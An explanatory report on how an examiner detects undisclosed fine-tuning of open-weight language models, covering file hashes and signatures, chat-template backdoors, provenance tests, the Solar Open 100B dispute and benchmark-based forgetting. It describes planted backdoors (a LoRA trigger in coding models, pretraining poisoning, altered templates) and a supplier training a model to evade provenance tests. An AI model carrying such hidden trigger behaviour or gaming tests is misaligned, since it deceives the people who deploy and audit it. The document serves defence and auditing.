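# Detecting Undisclosed Fine-Tuning from Changes in a Model's Capabilities, Probabilities and Weights

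## What the examiner has to decide

Undisclosed fine-tuning is further training that somebody gives a finished language model without telling its later users. This can happen because models now pass from one party to another, much as software libraries do. For example, a laboratory publishes a model, another firm adapts it, a hobbyist compresses the result and uploads it to a public site such as Hugging Face, and a company downloads it from there. Maor (2026), in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It*, attributes the spread of open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) to lower costs, data privacy and greater control, and warns that many organisations do not address the risks.

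To detect undisclosed fine-tuning, the examiner runs the same measurements on the model in doubt (the suspect model) and a trusted model (the reference model), then compares the results. The reference is usually the base model, the published model that somebody fine-tuned to make the suspect.

Suppose a company downloads a model to draft replies to its customers. The supplier describes it as a lightly adapted copy of a public base model, which the company can also download. The company wants to know whether anyone changed the copy in other ways. Its engineers already expect the copy to differ from the base model because of the disclosed adaptation, so their task is harder than checking whether the two models differ.

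### What fine-tuning changes

A language model reads and writes text in short pieces called tokens. A common word is often a single token, and a rare word is often split into several. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Researchers usually work with the logarithm of this probability, the log probability. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 after "The capital of France is", the log probability is about −0.11; at 0.6 it would be −0.51. Logarithms are convenient because the probability of a whole text is a product of many numbers below one, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

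log P(x₁ … xₙ) = log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + … + log P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

Each term is the log probability of one token given the tokens before it.

These probabilities depend on the model's weights, which Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes as "large tables of numbers" at the core of the model. As the model processes a text, each layer computes intermediate numbers called activations, which differ with every prompt even though the weights stay the same.

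Pretraining sets a model's weights by training it to predict the next token across a very large body of text, and fine-tuning adjusts them afterwards. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies prompts and the desired answers, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable. In reinforcement learning, a person or program grades the model's own answers, and the algorithm makes the higher-graded kinds more probable.

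Either method can adjust all the weights, but a technique called LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources, is very common. It leaves an original weight matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, to give a new matrix W + BA. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, but a LoRA of rank 16 (the width of the thin matrices) trains only 131,072, less than one per cent. The trainer can pass on the result as a small separate file, called an adapter, or add it into the full weights, in which case the recipient's files look like those of any other model.

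A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Microsoft compares it to a learned conditional instruction to do what the attacker chose whenever the trigger appears. The trigger can be a fixed phrase or a broader feature of the input, such as its subject or a date. The model behaves normally on all other inputs, so a few trial runs give the company in our example little assurance that there is no backdoor.

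### How cheap a hidden behaviour is

In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* (2026), Mada, of the security vendor AISLE, measured the cost of such an attack by using LoRA to plant the same hidden behaviour in five open-weight coding models from four vendors. Training took between 14 minutes and a few hours on a single graphics processor, at a computing cost of about $30. The models were trained to insert a harmless marker when they repaired code from one software project, and to behave normally otherwise. Every model inserted the marker on all 613 test prompts from that project and on none of the 328 prompts from elsewhere, and the repairs were correct throughout.

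AISLE sells protection against this kind of attack, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but others have reported similar costs. *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reported that a cybersecurity researcher had poisoned an open-weight model in about an hour for under $100. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) identifies her as Katie Paxton-Fear, a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security firm Semgrep. In November, *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu et al., 2026), written for Microsoft, warned that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can let an attacker run code on the victim's machine.

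All of this shows what the attack requires, but not how often anyone carries it out. Mada also tested only outputs and published no benchmark scores, token probabilities or weight comparisons for the five models. A fine-tune that a reader of the outputs would miss may therefore still have changed values that an examiner can measure.

An attacker can also plant a backdoor earlier, during pretraining. The AI company Anthropic, working with the UK AI Security Institute and The Alan Turing Institute, found that 250 malicious documents in the pretraining data were enough to plant simple backdoors in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters (individual weights). The number needed hardly grew with the size of the model. Comparing a suspect model with its base model can reveal only what was added after the base model was trained. If the base model already has a backdoor, the suspect has probably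 inherited it, and the comparison will not reveal it.

### Changed, disclosed, harmful

The company needs to find out whether the model changed, whether the supplier disclosed the change, and whether the change does harm. These questions are easy to confuse, and statistics can answer only the first. To judge disclosure, the examiner needs documents such as the model's description page, the licence, the contract and the supplier's training records. To establish harm, the examiner needs evidence of how the model behaves, ideally a prompt on which it reliably does something the company would not accept.

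A case from March 2026 shows that change, disclosure and harm are separate questions. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that the coding-tool company Cursor launched its model Composer 2 without mentioning that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI. Cursor confirmed the origin after users spotted references to Kimi and pressed for an explanation, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total computing and Cursor's own training for the rest.

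The model had changed a great deal, and at launch Cursor had not said where it came from, but nobody had tampered with it. Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, and called the arrangement "an authorized commercial partnership". A statistical test could have linked Composer 2 to Kimi K2.5, but no such test could have revealed the contract between the two companies.

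Disclosure can also be partial. Cursor later published its training recipe, but the DeepLearning.AI article *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* still lists the added pretraining and fine-tuning data for the successor, Composer 2.5, as undisclosed. The supplier in our running case has said only that its model was "lightly adapted", and there is no agreed measure of what counts as light. A statement such as "LoRA on 5,000 customer emails" would be much more useful, because the examiner could make a clean control, an innocent fine-tune of the base model that follows a similar recipe, and check whether the suspect model resembles it.

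Full disclosure does not make a model safe. In August 2026, the University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale for* (2026) reported that its researchers, with the non-profit FAR.AI, had tested 21 popular open-weight models and could defeat the built-in safeguards of every one. Somebody could publish a model with its safeguards removed and say so on the download page, and the model would still be dangerous.

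Examiners most easily go wrong when they infer intention from a measured change. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, looked for censorship in two Chinese models by comparing their activations with those of reference models. Both models diverged on politically sensitive questions about China, Qwen2.5 fairly clearly and DeepSeek only weakly. A control comparison between two versions of the American model Llama 2, before and after its training as an assistant, showed no such divergence. This links the divergence to the training that the Chinese models received after pretraining, but it does not show that anybody installed the behaviour on purpose, and Haselhorst and colleagues decline to say so. They also warn that a clean result from their detector does not prove that a model has no hidden behaviours.

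Undisclosed tampering, then, means a change that nobody told the recipient about and that the recipient would object to. Before finding tampering, the examiner has to establish that the model was changed, that the recipient wasn't told, and that there is a ground for objection.

The harm may also lie outside the weights. On 7 May 2026, HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* exposed a fake copy of an OpenAI model among the most popular items on Hugging Face. The uploader had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added a script that downloaded password-stealing software onto Windows machines. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, a figure HiddenLayer considered almost certainly inflated. Comparing benchmark scores or weights would not have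 caught that script, so an examiner checks the files and the model's lineage before running any statistics.

### What the examiner can see

How much the examiner can measure depends on the access that the supplier gives. Each level in the table includes the ones above it.

| Access to the suspect | What the examiner obtains | Comparisons with the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Answers to chosen prompts | Benchmark scores; how often each answer turns up over many tries |
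| Log probabilities | The probability of each token as well | How well each model predicts the same text (perplexity); how far apart their predictions lie (KL divergence); whether confidence matches accuracy (calibration) |
| Full weights | Every weight and activation as well | The suspect's weights minus the reference's (weight difference); the gap between the two models' internal states on the same text (activation difference) |

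Log probabilities can reveal changes that a benchmark misses. Suppose a fine-tune lowers the probability of the right answer to a question from 0.9 to 0.8. A benchmark that records only each model's top answer shows no change, because the right answer is still by far the most likely. An examiner with log probabilities sees the shift at once, from −0.11 to −0.22. With text alone, the examiner would have to ask both models the question many times. A hundred tries each would give about 90 right answers from one and 80 from the other, a gap only twice its standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation). Reaching a comfortable level of confidence about a single question would take several hundred tries.

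An examiner with the full weights can make measurements that no outside user can. Haselhorst and colleagues train the reference model further until its activations match the suspect model's on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, then search for prompts on which the two models still differ. Microsoft's scanner searches the suspect model for signs of a backdoor without using a reference model. It also needs the model files, so it cannot run on a model that the supplier offers only as an online service.

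The company in our case has downloaded both models, so it can use every row of the table. If it had rented the same model through a supplier's website, it might have had only the text. The company still needs the upper rows, because a difference in weights establishes that somebody trained the model further, but the company has to examine the model's behaviour to find out whether that training is a problem.

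### Two kinds of error

Most of these comparisons produce a number, and the examiner has to choose a threshold above which it counts as a warning. A model without undisclosed fine-tuning that scores above the threshold is a false positive, and a model with it that scores below is a false negative. Raising the threshold usually reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

Suppose three tampered models score 9, 6 and 4, and three untampered ones score 5, 3 and 2. A threshold of 5.5 produces no false positives but misses the tampered model that scored 4. Lowering the threshold to 3.5 catches all three tampered models but also flags the untampered one that scored 5.

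Researchers often judge a test by its AUC (area under the curve), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. The AUC is the chance that the test gives a randomly chosen tampered model a higher score than a randomly chosen innocent one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The six models above form nine pairs of one tampered and one innocent model. The tampered model scores higher in every pair except 4 against 5, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

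The AUC depends heavily on which models serve as the unchanged ones. Suppose the score is the size of the weight difference. An exact copy of the base model scores zero and every fine-tuned model scores more than zero, so the test separates the two groups with an AUC of 1. This result is useless to the company, because the supplier has already said that the model is an adapted copy. The company needs a test that separates tampered models from clean controls. The same score could do no better than guessing at that task, because a small LoRA that plants a backdoor may well change the weights less than a legitimate fine-tune on customer emails.

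## Checking the files and identifying the base model

If a supplier says that its model is an exact copy of a published one, the company can check this within minutes without running the model. It computes a cryptographic hash of each file, a short string that a standard formula derives from the file's contents, and compares it with the developer's hash. The widely used SHA-256 formula gives 64 characters for a file of any size, and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different string. Nobody has published a practical way to build a second file with the same SHA-256 hash. If the hashes match, the files are identical and the company doesn't need to compare benchmark scores.

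A mismatch is harder to interpret, because it shows only that at least one bit differs. Somebody may have planted a backdoor or just saved the same numbers in another file format. Many downloads are also quantised, meaning that their weights have been rounded to fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that the original developers usually publish full-precision weights and leave the smaller versions to volunteers. Even an honest volunteer's version will not have the same hash as the developer's file. The company can sometimes check the volunteer's version by repeating the conversion with the same version of the same tool and comparing the hashes.

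The company also needs to get the hash from the developer rather than from the page where it found the suspect model, since anyone who could replace the file there could probably replace the hash too.

### What a signature proves

A digital signature ties the hashes to a named publisher. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for signing AI models. The publisher's software hashes every file in the model, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens), and lists the hashes in a manifest. It then signs the manifest with a private key that only the publisher holds. The recipient checks the signature with the matching public key, hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the manifest.

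A single signature covers the whole set because a model is a collection of files that have to fit together. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), an industry paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, warns that signing the files one by one could let them become inconsistent with one another and would give recipients more to verify. It also warns that a thief who steals a long-lived signing key can use it to sign malicious files. One remedy is Sigstore, which issues short-lived certificates. It records each signing event in a public log, so anyone can check a model's signature against the log, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue.

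A valid signature shows who signed the files and that nobody has altered them since, which rules out tampering by the download site or anyone else along the way. The coalition states that it does not show that the model performs well or behaves safely. If the publisher signs a model that already contains a backdoor, the signature will still verify. An insider could also alter the model after training but before publication, so the coalition recommends signing at both points.

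The recipient also has to decide whose signatures to accept. In 2023 a security firm demonstrated an attack called PoisonGPT by uploading an altered open model under a name one letter away from the real developer's. Google (2023) argued that signing makes such attacks detectable, because a tampered model either fails verification or can be traced to whoever signed it. This helps only if the recipient checks the signer's name, because an impostor can also produce a valid signature under their own identity.

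In our running case, the company should look for two signatures. The base model developer's signature would confirm that the company's reference model is genuine. The supplier's would confirm that the company received what the supplier released, but the supplier's account is in doubt. The developer's signature cannot cover the adapted model, because fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore the hashes. The coalition proposes that whoever fine-tunes a model should sign the result and link the new signature to the old one, so that a recipient can trace the model's history. A supplier can also sign a statement naming the base model and training process it used. Even if the statement were false, the signature would show that the supplier made it, which would help settle whether the supplier disclosed the fine-tuning.

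All of these checks require the model's files. If the supplier runs the model on its own servers, the company has no files to hash and would need some other assurance, such as a cryptographic proof of which model produced an answer.

### Changes outside the weights

A model download contains more than weights, and some of the other contents also affect what the model does. The most important is often the chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the single sequence of tokens the model reads. It marks where the user's turn begins and ends, and it can add text the user never sees. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* explains that GGUF, a popular format for running models on local machines, can hold the template and system instructions in the same file as the weights. Fogel and colleagues counted over 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026.

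They also showed that changing only the template can give a model a hidden behaviour while its weights stay the same and it answers ordinary prompts normally. An examiner who compared the suspect's weights with the base model's would find no difference and might wrongly clear the model. Hashing the whole GGUF file would reveal a change, but not whether it was in the weights or the template.

An examiner can read a template, unlike billions of weights. *From discovery to large scale validation*, by Pillar Security, the firm where two of the attack's discoverers work, notes that anyone who reads the template can identify the added logic. The company should therefore extract the template and compare it line by line with the one that the base model's developer published. Legitimate templates can run to hundreds of lines and contain many conditions, so looking for differences from the original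 is more reliable than looking for suspicious-looking lines.

If the company runs each model with its own template in the later measurements, a difference in their scores may come from the templates. Both models should receive exactly the same tokens in any comparison meant to measure the weights.

### Testing whether one model comes from another

The supplier in our case says it adapted an existing model, so the company has to establish which one. The configuration file gives the number and size of the layers, and a mismatch with the claimed base model would be a warning. A match is weak evidence, because independent developers often choose the same sizes. If the company has the full weights of both models, it can subtract one set from the other to see whether they are unusually close. If it has only text output, it can use a provenance test, which checks statistically whether one model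 was derived from another.

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, built such a test from very simple measurements. The examiner sends the same short random prompts to the suspect, to the claimed parent and to several unrelated models, called controls. From each answer the examiner keeps only the first token. The prompts avoid predictable continuations: almost any model will follow "To be or not to" with "be", so agreement there would say nothing about ancestry. Each model gives its most probable token, and if an interface adds randomness, the examiner can repeat the prompt and take the most frequent answer. The similarity of two models is the share of prompts on which they agree:

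μ = (prompts on which both models give the same first token) / (all prompts)

No fixed value of μ proves descent, because two unrelated models trained on similar data may agree on more prompts than a heavily fine-tuned model and its parent do. The examiner uses the controls to estimate how much agreement to expect between unrelated models, then tests whether the suspect agrees with the claimed parent significantly more often than with each control.

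Suppose the company uses 1,000 prompts and three controls, and the suspect agrees with the claimed base model on 520 of the prompts. For each control, a z-test (a standard test for comparing two proportions) gives a p-value, the probability of a gap in agreement rates at least as large as the one observed if the claimed base model were no closer to the suspect than the control is.

| Control | Agreements with the suspect | p-value | Threshold |
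|---|---|---|---|
| A | 380 | below 0.000001 | 0.017 |
| B | 410 | below 0.000001 | 0.025 |
| C | 450 | 0.0009 | 0.05 |

The thresholds differ because the Holm–Bonferroni method corrects for the higher chance of a false positive when running three tests. It divides the usual 0.05 by three for the smallest p-value, by two for the next and by one for the largest. All three results pass, which supports the supplier's claim. If control C had agreed on 490 prompts instead, its p-value would have been about 0.09, and the company could not have concluded that the suspect came from the claimed base model. That would not have shown that the claim was false, since the test might only have needed more prompts.

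Nikolić and colleagues tried the method on over 600 models from Hugging Face, with between 30 million and 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90 to 95 per cent of the test's positive findings were correct (precision), and it found 80 to 90 per cent of the truly derived models (recall). The true parent was the most similar candidate in 93 per cent of cases in one collection of models and 89 per cent in the other.

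These figures come from a harder task than the company's, because the test had to pick the parent from a set of candidates. When the examiner suspected one particular parent, recall was similar and precision rose to nearly 100 per cent.

Recall rose with the number of prompts, but precision fell, because more prompts make smaller differences statistically significant. In the example above, suppose the suspect agrees with control C on 49 per cent of prompts and with the claimed parent on 52 per cent. With 1,000 prompts, that gap is within the range of chance, but with 3,000 prompts at the same rates, the p-value is about 0.01. The test then correctly detects that the suspect is closer to the claimed parent than to control C, but a gap this small could come from similar training data rather than descent.

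The choice of controls matters even more. When Nikolić and colleagues drew only four controls at random from their more varied collection, precision dropped below 10 per cent. That collection included models specialised for fields such as medicine and coding, and two coding models will agree with each other more than either agrees with a general chatbot. To test a coding model fairly, the examiner needs other coding models among the controls. But a control that itself descends from the claimed parent raises the baseline and can hide a real connection.

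The models in this study were small by current standards, and it is not yet known whether the same error rates hold at 100 billion parameters. Nikolić and colleagues also assumed that whoever customised the model was not trying to defeat the test. Someone trying to evade detection could add noise to the outputs or train the model to behave less like its parent.

### Comparing choices instead of words

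A provenance test that uses the first token can also fail because of differences in prompt format, even when nobody is trying to evade it. A base model continues raw text, whereas an assistant built from it usually receives prompts through a chat template and may start its answer with a polite opening. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) ran the test by Nikolić and colleagues on 770 pairs of models, prompting each model in the format its developer recommends. The AUC was 0.556, barely better than guessing, but it rose to 0.988 when they gave every model raw prompts. The company in our case controls both models and can use raw prompts too, but a customer who reaches the suspect model through a website usually cannot.

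Zhang and colleagues' own method, Stemma, avoids the problem by comparing the models' choices on multiple-choice questions. The answers "B" and "The answer is B" count as the same choice. The method starts from 3,000 questions in MMLU, a public collection of exam questions, and keeps 40 that suit the source model (the possible parent). For each question, the source must choose the same answer when the options are reordered, and prefer it by a clear margin, so that a little fine-tuning is unlikely to change it. The answer must also be wrong, and one that unrelated models rarely choose.

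Shared wrong answers help identify a base model, just as they help a teacher detect copying. Two good students will both get the easy questions right, but they are unlikely to make the same 40 unusual mistakes. In one example, Qwen-2.5-7B matched its own instruction-tuned version on 39 of the 40 selected questions, but matched an unrelated model from the same developer on only 10. On 40 random questions the gap was much smaller, with 32 matches against 21.

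The examiner asks the suspect each question four times, reordering the options each time, and the score is the share of the 160 answers that match the source's choices. Choosing the questions requires the source's token scores, but the suspect only has to return text. Across the 770 pairs, Stemma reached an AUC of 0.967. With the threshold set so that 1 per cent of unrelated pairs gave a false alarm, it found 87.8 per cent of the related pairs. That false-alarm rate is tolerable when the company checks one named base model, but an examiner who compared the suspect with 500 unrelated models would expect about five false matches.

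With raw prompts throughout, the first-token test ranked pairs slightly better overall than Stemma (0.988 against 0.965). Stemma did better at the strict 1 per cent threshold, which matters more when a false accusation would do serious harm.

Stemma works only if the supplier has not adapted the model or the software around it to recognise the test questions, block them or change the answers. Zhang and colleagues assume this, but a supplier with something to hide has a motive to interfere, and the questions come from a public collection. The company can reduce the risk by running the downloaded model on its own machines, without any hidden filter in the supplier's software. The supplier could still have trained the model to answer MMLU questions differently, so a private set of questions would be safer. Zhang and colleagues advise against using the score as the only basis for attributing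 a model to a source.

The score also identifies only a model's family, not its direct parent. In their benchmark, two models counted as related if they belonged to the same family, even when neither was derived from the other. The company can use a high score to place the suspect in the Qwen-2.5-7B family, but not to determine which member the supplier started from.

### The dispute over Solar Open 100B

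A public dispute in South Korea in January 2026 shows how a comparison without a proper baseline can mislead. The start-up Upstage had built Solar Open 100B for a government project that required teams to train their models from scratch. On 1 January, Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of the start-up Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage had derived the model from GLM-4.5-Air, made by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. He cited a 96.8 per cent similarity between certain weights in the two models, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*.

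Those weights belonged to LayerNorm, a step that keeps the numbers inside a model within a stable range. Each LayerNorm in these two models has 4,096 weights, one multiplier for each number that passes through it. Ko compared them by cosine similarity, which treats each set of weights as an arrow in 4,096-dimensional space and measures how closely the arrows point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

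The result is 1 for arrows in the same direction and 0 for arrows at right angles. In most weight matrices, entries are positive about as often as negative, so two unrelated models would score close to 0 and a score of 0.968 would be very surprising. But developers usually start LayerNorm weights at 1, and most stay positive during training, so the arrows from any two models point in roughly the same direction.

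Two unrelated models can have a high cosine similarity simply because their weights share a nonzero average. If the weights in both models vary independently around an average m with a standard deviation s, their cosine similarity will be about m² / (m² + s²). With m = 1 and s = 0.2, this gives 1 / 1.04, or about 0.96.

Upstage replied on 2 January with a livestreamed public session. Its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, argued that high LayerNorm similarity is normal between independent models. KoreaTechDesk reports that he compared the accusation to alleging that one English dictionary was copied from another because both contain the same alphabet. He also showed training logs, checkpoints and curves of the model's error, which began high and fell gradually, as expected for a model trained from random weights.

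Some of Kim's other arguments were weaker. According to Digital Today, he said that the disputed weights made up only about 0.0004 per cent of the model, and that this showed the other 99.9996 per cent to be completely different. The first figure is right, since two sets of 4,096 weights in each of 48 layers come to about 393,000 out of 100 billion. But it shows only how little of the model Ko had compared, not whether the rest was similar. Kim also said that the two tokenizers shared only about 80,000 entries, 41 per cent of Solar's vocabulary, whereas tokenizers of the same family usually share over 70 per cent. This supports Upstage's case, though a developer can replace a tokenizer and keep most of the weights. Upstage had used some open-source code for running the model and had updated the licence notice, but the shared code does not establish that the weights were shared.

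Ko apologised on 3 January for going public before cross-checking his result. His company, Sionic AI, then published a revised analysis on GitHub, *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*. It subtracts the average from each set of weights before comparing them, which turns cosine similarity into the Pearson correlation. This removes the shared direction and leaves only how the weights vary around their average. The analysis also adds the missing comparisons, with a model derived from GLM-4.5-Air (INTELLECT-3) and with an independent model (Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE).

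| Pair | Relationship | Cosine similarity | Correlation after subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar and GLM | In dispute | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| GLM and INTELLECT-3 | Known fine-tune | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GLM and Phi | Independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |

By the original measure, GLM looked more like the independent model than like Solar. After the correction, only the known fine-tune stood out. Layers at different positions in Solar and GLM also had an average cosine similarity of 0.94, almost the same as matching layers. If Upstage had started from GLM's weights, the matching layers should have been distinctly more similar.

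The correlation of 0.01 removed the reason for suspicion, but Sionic AI does not conclude that Solar is independent, because LayerNorm weights are too small a part of a model to decide the question alone. It recommends methods that use the larger weight matrices or the models' internal activations. The best evidence for independence was therefore Upstage's training record, which comparing the two finished models could not have provided.

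### What goes wrong with the wrong reference

A mistake about the base model affects every later measurement. If the company picked an unrelated model as its reference, the two would differ almost everywhere because they came from separate pretraining runs. The company would probably notice this. It could more easily overlook a reference from the right family but the wrong version.

Developers often publish both a pretrained model and an instruction-tuned version, which they have trained further to follow requests. Suppose that on some benchmark the pretrained version scores 40, the instruction-tuned version 75 and the suspect 72. If the supplier started from the instruction-tuned version, its fine-tuning lowered the score by 3 points. A company that compared the suspect with the pretrained version would instead record a gain of 32 points and miss the drop. The effects of the developer's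 own instruction tuning would also make a small hidden change very hard to find.

The provenance tests do not fully solve this problem. Stemma groups the versions together. When there are several possible parents, the first-token test identifies one only if it is significantly closer to the suspect than all the others, so the test can be inconclusive when two versions are nearly identical, even if the family is obvious. The company has the full weights, so it can compare the suspect with each published version. The true starting point will normally be the closest.

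The company should use the closest ancestor that it has good reason to trust as its reference, even if the supplier's model has a closer one. Suppose the supplier started from a hobbyist's fine-tune of the public base model, and the hobbyist had planted a backdoor. A comparison with the hobbyist's version would miss the backdoor because both models contain it. A comparison with the public base model could reveal it, but mixed with everything else that the hobbyist and the supplier changed. The company should therefore measure any untrusted models in between separately. It should also record the hash of the reference files, because a developer can update a model without changing its name.

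## Comparing benchmark scores with the base model

Once the company has a trusted reference model, it can test both models on the same benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, called items, with a rule for marking the answers. A model's capability profile consists of its scores on a fixed set of benchmarks and its mark on every item. The item marks are worth keeping because two models can get the same total score while getting different questions right.

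### Setting the same exam

Besides giving both models the same items and prompts, the company should use the same decoding (the rule for picking each token), marking program, software and hardware for both. A difference in any of these can change a score more than a fine-tune does. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), Qwen3-8B scored 34.7 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with its thinking mode off and 11.3 per cent with it on. If the company tested the base model in one mode and the suspect in the other, it could record a 23-point difference even if the models were identical.

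A bug in the program that runs a model can also lower its scores. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) found in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that a compressed version of Llama 3.3 70B scored 17.7 per cent on a set of benchmarks, compared with 57.2 per cent for the original. The drop was much smaller when they spot-checked the compressed model in another program, which suggested a bug in the first.

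Marking programs also make mistakes. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* that a coding model might answer a question about American presidents and then continue with computer code, making the answer hard to extract. Such a model can lose marks even though it still has the knowledge. The company can catch these mistakes by reading a sample of the answers.

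The marks on some questions will change even when every setting matches. Computers round the result of each calculation, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). The order of the additions depends on the hardware, the software and even the other requests the computer is handling at the time. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the rest of the answer can then change too.

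Kübler and colleagues measured this effect on an unchanged Llama 3.1 8B with 25,282 items. Repeating the same command changed the mark on 1.3 per cent of items. Using other software, another type of graphics processor or a single processor instead of eight changed 2.4 to 2.8 per cent. The total score moved by at most 0.14 points, because gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Before testing the suspect, the company should run the base model several times to learn how many marks change when nobody has altered the weights. These repeated runs matter even more for models that write out long chains of reasoning, for which Kübler and colleagues cite accuracy differences of up to 9 per cent between equivalent set-ups.

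The benchmarks should cover unrelated skills, such as factual knowledge, mathematics, coding, common sense, following instructions and refusing harmful requests. A single average over all the benchmarks can hide large changes. *CapTrack* (2026) found that models whose average had hardly moved after further training had often become much less robust or less consistent over several turns of conversation.

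### Why training on one task moves other scores

Fine-tuning a model on customer emails can change its score in mathematics because the same weights serve both tasks. If the training data contain no mathematics, training does not penalize changes to the weights that make correct solutions less probable. Researchers call the resulting loss of old abilities "forgetting".

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) includes a proof for a simplified case in which a model produces its old behaviour a fraction β of the time and the new behaviour the rest of the time. In supervised fine-tuning on new data alone, the training error falls steadily as β shrinks and is lowest at β = 0. Training therefore pushes the model to abandon the old behaviour completely, even though it could keep both. Real fine-tuning usually stops well short of that point.

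Fine-tuning harms some skills more than others. In one experiment in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, researchers fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,000 synthetic news passages. Its score on questions about the passages rose from 15.5 to 40.9 per cent, while its other scores changed as follows.

| Benchmark | Pretrained version | Instruction-tuned version (the starting point) | After fine-tuning on the news |
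|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 57.2 | 80.7 | 65.8 |
| Hard mathematics (MATH-Hard) | 27.4 | 49.9 | 24.5 |
| Coding (HumanEval) | 56.1 | 78.7 | 69.5 |
| Exam knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 42.1 | 42.9 | 38.3 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 29.1 | 30.3 | 28.4 |
| Multi-step reasoning (MuSR) | 38.1 | 39.8 | 40.7 |

The largest losses came in the three skills that the developer had improved most after pretraining. Fine-tuning had moved the model part of the way back towards its pretrained version, and its mathematics score fell slightly below that version's. Across four models, the correlation between a benchmark's earlier gain and its later loss ranged from 0.56 to 0.98. Some scores rose for the same reason. Qwen3-8B had scored lower than its pretrained version on Big-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning puzzles, and training on the news passages raised its score from 47.4 to 53.9 per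 cent.

If the supplier's model is worse than the base model at mathematics and following instructions, an ordinary fine-tune on emails could fully explain the drop. A loss of safety behaviour can also be innocent. Fine-tuning often erodes it, which is why *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) included safety tests in its study of forgetting. A large gain in a skill unrelated to emails would be harder to explain, unless the pretrained version already had a higher score.

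The training recipe also affects how benchmark scores change. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on two tasks with the same settings. Its score on arithmetic word problems rose by about six points after training on medical exam questions, but by only about one after training on a Chinese task about identifying opinions.

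Another experiment varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained at the lowest rate kept 97 per cent of its previously correct answers on unrelated benchmarks. At a rate a hundred times higher, it kept only 33 per cent and got worse at the task it was meant to learn. Two fine-tunes with the same purpose can therefore have very different benchmark scores, so a clean control is useful only if its training recipe resembles the supplier's.

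### KL divergence and forgetting

One measure that helps to predict forgetting is KL divergence, which describes how far one set of probabilities lies from another. If the base model gives each possible next token x a probability P(x), and the fine-tuned model gives it Q(x), the divergence is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

where the sum runs over all tokens. It is zero when the models agree exactly. If the base model gives "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.1, and the fine-tuned model gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.2), or about 0.037.

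Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained dozens of versions of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, some with supervised fine-tuning and others with reinforcement learning. They then tested every version on six unrelated benchmarks. The versions trained with reinforcement learning improved at the new task, and their scores on the six benchmarks barely changed. Supervised fine-tuning produced similar scores on the new task only when the model also lost old abilities, and the loss was largest when the new task was mathematics.

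Shenfeld and colleagues looked for the cause in a network small enough to train fully many times. They taught it to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing, then fine-tuned it only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so the network could succeed with many different sets of predictions, some much closer to its original ones than others.

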